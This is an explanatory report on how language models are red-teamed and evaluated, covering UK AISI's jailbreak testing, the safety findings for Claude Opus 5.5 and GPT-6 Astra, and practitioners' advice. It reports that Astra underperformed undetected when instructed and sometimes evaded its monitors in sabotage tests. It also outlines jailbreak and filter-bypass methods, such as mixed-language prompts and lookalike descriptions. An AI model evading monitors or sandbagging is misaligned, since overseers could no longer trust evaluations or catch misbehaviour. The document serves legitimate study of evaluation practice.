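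The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), another government body, began a longer collaboration with OpenAI in May 2025. Its team tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many requests. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The team attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the team attacked again. They met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

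UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It had found a set of universal jailbreaks by hand and with automated attacks, and OpenAI used that set both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. Human testing, automated testing and a fixed test set thus all contributed to better monitors. Other faults lay in the product's configuration, where harmful content could enter or leave without passing through moderation, and tests of the model alone would have missed them.

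By the end, evading all the safeguards took sophisticated methods, and developing such an attack set off many moderation flags. With bans in force, OpenAI would probably have caught an ordinary attacker before the attack succeeded. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. This judgment is more convincing because the testers had privileged access, which let them find weaknesses that outsiders would have struggled to reach.

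### Claude Opus 5.5

By 2026, major releases came with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The table draws on the summary of that model's *System Card* (2026) and on the announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

| Finding | Where it came from | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| At least as capable as Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test reported | Benchmarks | Stricter safeguards against cyber misuse, for the time being |
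| Not capable enough to count as a source of help with novel chemical or biological weapons | A set of evaluations, not divided by method | Same extra biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| No jailbreak of critical severity found | Tests of the cyber safeguards | None stated |
| Slightly more harmful replies to single requests than Opus 5 | Standard test set | None stated |
| Worse than Opus 5 in conversations about surveillance and influence operations, better in those about biological weapons | Tests over several turns | None stated |
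| Refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, when working as an agent | Agent tests without the product's extra safeguards | None stated |
| Far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers | Internal measures, with consistent findings from outside testers | None stated |
| Best score so far on the automated behavioural audit | Thousands of simulated scenarios | Anthropic cites it in the announcement |

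Both stated effects concern the model's capabilities rather than its tendencies, and both changed the release conditions without stopping the release. The change was large for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block some legitimate work while it tries to reduce false alarms.

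The low refusal rate was measured on the model without the protections that surround the product, so it is less alarming than it looks. Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than the other models. It seems more compliant in general, though redirecting cyber tasks partly offsets this.

Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports. According to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent had succeeded in 129 scenarios, so a new model could not improve on its result in that set.

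Anthropic describes the behavioural audit as its most comprehensive test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Models presumably play the users and grade the results, since there are thousands of scenarios to run. Anthropic recently added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The incident scenarios resemble the shop's regression tests, except that the failures they are based on happened outside a test.

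Opus 5.5 achieved a record score on the audit but did not receive the most favourable risk rating. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", whereas in July its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had called the alignment risk of Fable 5 "very low". The rating depends on more than the audit. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, one of which is its alignment assessment. The others rest on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trains its models. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

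Judgement plays a large part when benchmarks are saturated. Writing about the July card in *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". That is a little harsh, because a company can reason carefully from other evidence, but readers can't rerun a judgement as they could a benchmark.

Outside testing of Opus 5.5 was narrow. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It examined whether the model was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic and did not try to assess the model's alignment. Someone who reads in the announcement that METR tested the model before release could easily assume that it checked much more.

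### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares it mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Finding | Where it came from | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the Critical level of cyber capability, the first OpenAI model to do so | Capability tests, not divided by method | Delay for more testing, stronger controls, strongest features for trusted testers only |
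| More resistant to jailbreaks than Sol | Offline tests, replayed old jailbreaks, inside and outside testers, new automated attackers | OpenAI repaired weaknesses during testing |
| Safer replies to difficult requests, with fewer needless refusals | Requests from real use and from human red-teaming | None stated |
| About half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol | Simulation with over 54,000 internal programming tasks | None stated |
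| Harder to monitor than Sol | Tests that instruct the model to evade its monitors | Released, with further investigation |

At the Critical level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model might reach this level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This finding had the clearest effect on release timing of any in the two tables.

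Benchmark scores alone could hardly have determined the level. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the hardest item, and the 42.4% is hard to interpret without judging how closely the tasks resemble attacks on well-protected systems.

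Of the work in either document, the jailbreak testing combines the methods most fully. OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing, had people inside and outside the company look for new ones, and then ran its latest automated attackers, which the overview does not name. If OpenAI also used their attacks in training, as it did with GPT-Red for GPT-5.6, Astra's improvement may be smaller against attackers that were not used in its training.

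The simulation's tasks are realistic because OpenAI took them from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. But "half as many flags" could mean 5 instead of 10 or 500 instead of 1,000, and some of the flags may be false alarms.

The finding on monitoring makes the ratio harder to interpret. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write before acting. It found that Astra has more control over this text than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When told to perform badly in a test, Astra could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors in sabotage tasks. If the flags in the simulation depended on the written reasoning, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour becoming less visible. OpenAI points out that Astra evaded monitors largely when instructed to, and that its other evaluations show fewer violations of security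 limits than Sol's. Both points are fair, but any evaluation that relies on written reasoning has the same weakness. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

Some of Astra's scores changed after release. OpenAI (2026) records in the system card's change log that it corrected the HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. It also updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone comparing a later model with Astra will have to check which edition of the card the figures come from.

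### Selective publication and missing comparisons

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which tests to describe and in how much detail. Both published unfavorable results, such as the low refusal rate of Opus 5.5 and the weaker monitoring of Astra, so the documents are more than advertising. Readers still can't tell how many tests the companies ran but didn't report.

The outside tests don't fully solve this problem. OpenAI itself wrote the account of the work by CAISI and UK AISI. METR drafted its summary on Opus 5.5, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses this at the top of the page.

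None of the case reports compares a model with one prepared the same way but without one of the methods. Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol, but OpenAI changed the training data, the safety training and the model itself between the two, so, as with GPT-5.6, nobody can say how much automated attacks contributed. Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 Opus with and without its standing instructions comes closest to such an experiment, which was possible because removing a paragraph of instructions takes almost no effort.

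The order in which the methods are used also affects how many problems each is credited with finding. Suppose the shop's human testers find 20 leaks, the shop repairs them, and an attacker model then finds 5 more. A case report would credit the testers with 20 and the model with 5. But if the model had gone first, it might have found 15 of those 20, leaving the testers with the leaks that are harder to find. The shop could easily check this by also running the attacker model on an unrepaired copy of the chatbot.

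## What practitioners said a robust evaluation system should include

Developers, evaluation companies and academic researchers who have published advice on testing language models broadly agree that testers should combine several methods. They disagree about how closely to follow a fixed procedure, how much to automate, and how involved the developer should be. Most of the advice comes from experience rather than experiments, and many of the people who gave it would benefit if others followed it.

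### Who gave the advice

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about testing their own products. Anthropic's posts of October 2023 (by Deep Ganguli, Nicholas Schiefer, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark) and June 2024 both describe the company's testing difficulties and end with requests to policymakers. Ahmad and colleagues' 2024 paper describes OpenAI's use of outside testers. Both companies know the problems firsthand, but they also stand to gain from standards that resemble what they already do.

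In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) offer guidelines based largely on cybersecurity. They work at Pattern Labs, which designs evaluations and could win customers if developers followed the advice. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the guidelines in experiments.

CSET (2025) published a blog post after a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and companies. The post combines their views with recommendations, but it doesn't name the participants or explain how CSET chose them, so it's hard to know how many supported each recommendation.

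Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attacks. They found 107 suitable people by searching public websites for such collections, and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, and all 22 had a background in computer science. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part, so the study is better evidence about academic research than about testing inside companies. The researchers specialise in human-computer interaction, and they recommend more work by that field.

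Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed red-teamers, content moderators and product managers in China. They recruited through professional and social networks and asked participants to suggest others, which can produce a group with similar views. The paper reports 17 interviews but breaks down only 15 participants by employer, perhaps because the researchers excluded two who tested AI for textile factories. Six of the 15 worked on AI risks inside technology companies. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

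Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, based their argument in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* on their earlier research with content moderators, who review posts for social media platforms. They did not interview red-teamers for the paper.

The main sceptics are Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), also at Carnegie Mellon. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises that they found through public reports and news stories. They want companies to disclose more, which would also make research like theirs easier.

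### The components they asked for

There is no agreed list of components. Participants at the workshop acknowledged that red-teaming had no established best practices, and Feffer and colleagues found no consensus on its scope, its structure or who should do it. The table therefore combines requests that different people made separately.

| Component | Who asked for it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmarks | Anthropic in 2023; Ahmad and colleagues | Testers can repeat them quickly and cheaply and compare models |
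| Domain experts | Anthropic in 2024; Ahmad and colleagues; Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Only a specialist can recognise some harms |
| Testers from several languages and cultures | Anthropic in 2024; Ahmad and colleagues | What counts as harm varies with law, language and custom |
| Model-based red-teaming | Anthropic in 2024; Ahmad and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues, as a support for human testers | It produces more tests in less time and can spare people some harmful material |
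| Human checks on model-written tests and judges | Anthropic in 2023, as its own practice; people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | Models can be biased, invent facts and give inconsistent verdicts |
| Independent audit | Anthropic in 2023 and 2024; Ahmad and colleagues; Feffer and colleagues | Outsiders bring other expertise and have fewer conflicts of interest |
| Repeated testing, including after release | CSET; Ren and colleagues, for the whole development cycle | One exercise describes a system at one moment |
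| A stated link from results to decisions | Gekker and colleagues; Anthropic in 2024; Ahmad and colleagues; Feffer and colleagues | Otherwise a serious finding may change nothing |

When several sources recommend the same component, practitioners have probably run into the same problem, but that doesn't prove the component solves it. None of the sources compared a system that had all eight components with one that lacked some.

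#### Experts, languages and cultures

A researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that only a professional can assess the accuracy of some replies, such as instructions for making poison gas. Yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous a reply is.

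Most of Anthropic's red-teaming in 2024 was in English and from the perspective of people in the United States. To widen it, the company worked with Singapore's media regulator and the AI Verify Foundation on tests in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay, with topics chosen for Singaporean users.

Translating an English test set would not be enough. One interviewee asked a model in two languages whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The model gave a harsh, sarcastic answer in English, while in Chinese it told him not to worry and to keep using the phone. Another interviewee couldn't decide whether questions about cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. A third had found that sentences mixing several languages could get unsafe responses from a model that was safe in each language separately.

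#### Human checks

Most of the interviewees trusted human judgement more than a model's, but only eight reported using it, usually because there was too much to read. One had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. Another recommended testing a judge model strictly on a small set of replies before relying on it, which would take few resources and could reveal the kinds of error that distort attack success rates.

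Human checkers can be careless too. Most interviewees mentioned no particular criteria for choosing the people who checked replies, and one who hired anonymous crowdworkers worried that they might rush to earn more. Anthropic noted in 2023 that checking model-written tests by hand brings back the known problems of human evaluation, such as results that depend on a person's creativity and motivation. The shop could reduce these problems by having two people independently label the same sample of replies and measuring how often they agree.

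#### Testing again, and testing the whole product

A red-teaming result can change because the developer has altered the model, improved its safeguards or hired different testers. CSET therefore recommends regular exercises, or making red-teaming part of an organisation's normal testing. It also wants testers to examine whole systems, including their connections to services such as search engines.

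It also suggests releasing a product to a small group of users first, as in a software beta test, so that red-teamers could learn how people use it. For the shop, a month of conversations with 200 volunteers might show that many customers paste in whole emails, which neither its testers nor its attacker model had tried. The volunteers would probably not reveal a rare leak, so the trial would help the shop choose better tests but not replace them.

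#### From results to decisions

Gekker and colleagues advise testers to start with the decision that the results will inform. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official proceeds in four steps:

1. Decide how the results will be used. Here, experts will analyse them and then make the decision.
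2. Narrow the threat. The official is concerned only with developers who work at the infrastructure they might attack.
3. Find the abilities that would make a critical difference. These developers can already program and know the site, so the official tests whether the AI system could help them move from one computer to another inside the network.
4. Set a threshold. The system might count as dangerous if it could do this with a high probability of escaping standard security software.

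They think a good threshold is easy to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a system has crossed it. They want any arguments about it settled before the tests. This is sensible, because once the results are in, people know which interpretation would delay the product, and that could bias them. For example, the shop might decide in advance that one confirmed leak of a customer's address will stop a release, but that a fault that only confirms email addresses will not if engineers repair it within a week.

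The two developers differ on who should set the thresholds. Anthropic asked policymakers to encourage companies to tie red-teaming to clear conditions for developing or releasing models, citing its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. Ahmad and colleagues call for "externally specified thresholds", along with ways of holding developers accountable for the risks found. An external threshold offers more protection because a company can relax one it set for itself, but Ahmad and colleagues don't say who should set it.

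### Standard procedures or open exploration

In 2023, Anthropic described red-teaming as "more art than science" and wanted a repeatable process so that people could compare models. In 2024, it added that developers may test the same threat with different techniques, or use the same technique in different ways. It also asked governments to fund NIST to develop technical standards, and proposed certifying organisations that follow them.

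CSET suggests some smaller steps, such as also attacking a version of the model without safeguards when an exercise is meant to test them. If attacks succeed 5% of the time with the safeguards and 6% without, the safeguards add little, but a rate of 60% without them would show that they matter a great deal. CSET also suggests measuring how much testers have to change a prompt before it works on each version, using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Edit distance is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether a tactic is new, because changing one word can introduce a new tactic while rewriting a whole paragraph may not.

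The objection to standard procedures is that testers who follow detailed instructions may find only what the instructions describe. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods designed to work on every system rely on broad, predefined attacks and lose the context needed to judge problems such as misinformation or bias. An interviewee who had run public competitions doubted that any collection of attacks could be representative, because new attacks keep appearing.

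Feffer and colleagues point out that open instructions avoid steering testers towards particular faults but can make the results less relevant to real use. In exercises with little time, some testers kept returning to one subject because harmful replies about it were easy to get. None of the six exercises gave a large group of ordinary people both open instructions and plenty of time. The researchers think that combination might produce more variety, although experts would have to help assess the results.

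Alvarado Garcia and colleagues criticise open exploration on different grounds. Twenty of their 22 interviewees saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible messages for many different ones that succeeded. They seldom asked who would be harmed, and 19 studied only single messages. The researchers recommend designing scenarios around particular people and uses, such as teenagers who treat a chatbot as a friend, and following the conversation as it develops. This would make the search narrower but more relevant to those users.

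The interviews also show a trade-off in fixing categories of harm before testing. One interviewee chose 22 categories in advance, while another collected real users' attempts to manipulate a chatbot and then sorted them into six types. Preset categories help testers cover known risks systematically, but testers may overlook new kinds of harm. Sorting the results afterwards can reveal new harms but depends more on the researcher's judgement.

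OpenAI uses both approaches. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it gives testers open instructions to discover new risks, and fixed subjects, threat models and report formats to examine known ones. Standardizing what testers record could settle much of the disagreement, because it restricts them much less than standardizing what they try. If every tester noted the model version, the time spent and the full conversation, others could interpret the results even though each tester had explored freely.

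### Automation and the people who do the testing

Red-teamers may spend their working days provoking and reading violent, hateful or sexual material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this work can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and that red-teamers have to think like people who would cause harm. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

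Testers work under very different conditions. Zhang and colleagues distinguish employed or contracted experts, workers supplied by outsourcing firms, crowdworkers paid by the task, and unpaid volunteers. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers and visitors to public events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that even employed red-teamers may have little training in languages, culture, history, law or ethics, because their employers don't ask for or reward this knowledge.

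Ren and colleagues report that vulnerable red-teamers were marginalised in the organisations they studied, and link this to resistance and inertia among employers. How organisations could protect testers from harm was still an open question in a 2024 workshop proposal, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*.

Ahmad and colleagues expect better automated methods to let people spend less time reviewing harmful content and more time on the most valuable work. In 2023, Anthropic reported that people judged models trained with its *Constitutional AI* method to be less harmful than models trained with human red-teaming. That method used a language model both to write attacks and to choose between answers, so the improvement can't be credited to model-written attacks alone.

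Zhang and colleagues accept that automation saves time and money, but they fear, based on what happened in social media moderation, that it will weaken human judgement. As platforms automated moderation, companies expected the remaining moderators to work faster without more support, which may have worsened their conditions. Many moderators quit, and some sued. Software also flagged harmless posts on sensitive subjects, such as LGBTQ+ issues, which people then had to review. Automated systems removed pictures of women breastfeeding and failed to detect hate speech on Facebook during the crisis in Myanmar.

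The parallel is plausible but incomplete. Moderators must handle whatever users post, while a company can decide how many attacks its attacker model writes and how many replies people read. But the company could easily make the same mistake. In the earlier example of the shop's 500,000 tests, one person would need about eight weeks to check the flagged replies, most of them false alarms. If the tests concerned violent threats instead of addresses, people wouldn't have to write the attacks, but someone would still spend those eight weeks reading unpleasant material.

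Zhang and colleagues therefore want tools that support testers' skill. Software could introduce new testers to disturbing material gradually, turn realistic images into drawings before anyone sees them, or write variations of an expert's prompt. It could also handle obvious violations and leave the difficult cases to people, though reviewing only difficult cases may be more tiring than reviewing a mixture. The team has not tested any of these proposals on red-teamers.

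### Inside knowledge or independence

The developer usually knows best how to bring out its model's full capabilities, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Anthropic's 2023 post describes this conflict in an audit by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested whether Anthropic's models could acquire resources, copy themselves or become hard to shut down. Anthropic had expected a straightforward collaboration but had to provide full-time scientific and engineering help.

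ARC also withheld some details of its methods from Anthropic, as auditors often do to protect the integrity of a test. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about those methods. It argued that getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult research and that most of the expertise is inside AI companies. The argument is fair, because a test that underestimates a dangerous model is worse than no test if people rely on it. But a developer that knows the details of an audit could, deliberately or not, prepare its model to pass.

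National security testing makes cooperation harder. Some testers need security clearance and may be unable to tell the developer everything they found, so the developer may not fully understand the fault it has to fix. A model might also produce legally controlled information during a test. Anthropic asked for a legal safe harbour for companies that work with governments and other outsiders on such tests. Anthropic would benefit from this protection, although the outside testers might need it too.

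*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* points out that independent testers have to negotiate access with developers, whose goodwill also determines whether the testers' findings lead to anything. A researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that OpenAI had cut off his lab's access to its models after the lab's red-teaming triggered a warning for breaking the terms of use.

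Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. Ahmad and colleagues note that these testers may have research or business interests of their own, and that early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage. Feffer and colleagues add that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that the company stop a release, while an external team that does recommend it often has no power to enforce it. They suggest teams with both internal and external members, and rules requiring companies to disclose what their teams recommended and how they responded.

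Anthropic proposed funding government bodies and non-profit organisations to test models together with developers, and having companies give vetted outside groups access. The UK AI Security Institute's later work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was close to this arrangement, because the testers could use inside knowledge but did not work for the company. OpenAI still decided what access to provide.

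### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every AI risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They were responding partly to a 2023 US executive order that mentioned red-teaming eight times but left open who should do it, which risks to look for and what should happen afterwards.

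The researchers examined six red-teaming exercises: those on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two generations of Anthropic's models, and the public event at the DEF CON security conference. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three of the reports included specific examples of harmful replies, and none disclosed the exercise's full cost. The reports often gave too little detail about fixes for outsiders to tell whether the developer had dealt with the risks. The researchers worry that a company could use red-teaming as a stamp of approval without revealing what it found or fixed.

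They found similar problems in the research papers. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms they considered beyond dispute, such as leaks of private data. They argue that researchers have put too much effort into the first group. This argument is the weaker part of their case, because people who disagree about where hate speech begins can still agree that some of it does serious damage.

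They also found that developers seldom responded publicly to reported weaknesses. In one exception, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data and told OpenAI, which changed the product only after they published their paper 90 days later.

Ren and colleagues draw on earlier research on organisations that may explain this. It shows that when an organisation can't easily measure whether a practice works, it tends to add procedures and lose sight of the practice's purpose. A red team could then complete all its paperwork on time but find few problems. Companies also have a reason to keep bad results private, since publishing them might damage their reputation.

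Feffer and colleagues, who are sceptical of red-teaming, acknowledge that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also accept that companies may do effective work without publishing it. They object to treating red-teaming as a guarantee, and recommend using it alongside audits and other evaluations.

OpenAI largely agrees. Ahmad and colleagues cite the criticism where they write that red-teaming alone is "not a panacea", and they thank Michael Feffer for his advice on their paper. They also give examples of findings that led to changes. In one, testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 got past its filter for sexual content by describing innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. CSET distinguishes more strictly between testing and fixing. Red-teaming only measures security,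 and somebody still has to improve it. A poor response to the findings is therefore a failure by the developer rather than of the test, though the public may not notice the difference if the developer advertises the test.

The lack of a cancelled release is also weaker evidence than it seems. The DEF CON event tested models that were already public, and Anthropic describes its 2022 crowdworker project as pure research, carried out before it had released Claude, so neither exercise could have stopped a launch. A developer can also respond usefully by repairing the fault or delaying the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI quickly repaired the faults in ChatGPT Agent, which suggests that findings can lead to prompt action, though an ordinary software fault is often easier to repair than a model's tendency to leak its training data.

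Feffer and colleagues wrote a list of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after their work, to make empty exercises easier to recognise. Before testing, a team should specify the version of the model, the threat, the acceptable level of risk and the standard for success. Afterwards, it should say who is responsible for repairs and how someone will check that the repairs worked. At a minimum, the public report should cover the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, the repairs that followed and any other evaluations of the same system. The researchers offer the list as a starting point and have not tested whether teams that use it find more problems.

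When NIST asked for public comments on red-teaming, some companies with experience of it also requested concrete instructions. This supports the sceptics' view that the practice was less rigorous than the executive order implied.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list the European Union's AI Act among the regulations that now include red-teaming, and one of their interviewees in Spain was assessing models against the Act's requirements. Legal duties to red-team could make the practice more common without improving it, because a developer might satisfy a loosely worded duty with a short exercise whose results nobody has to act on.
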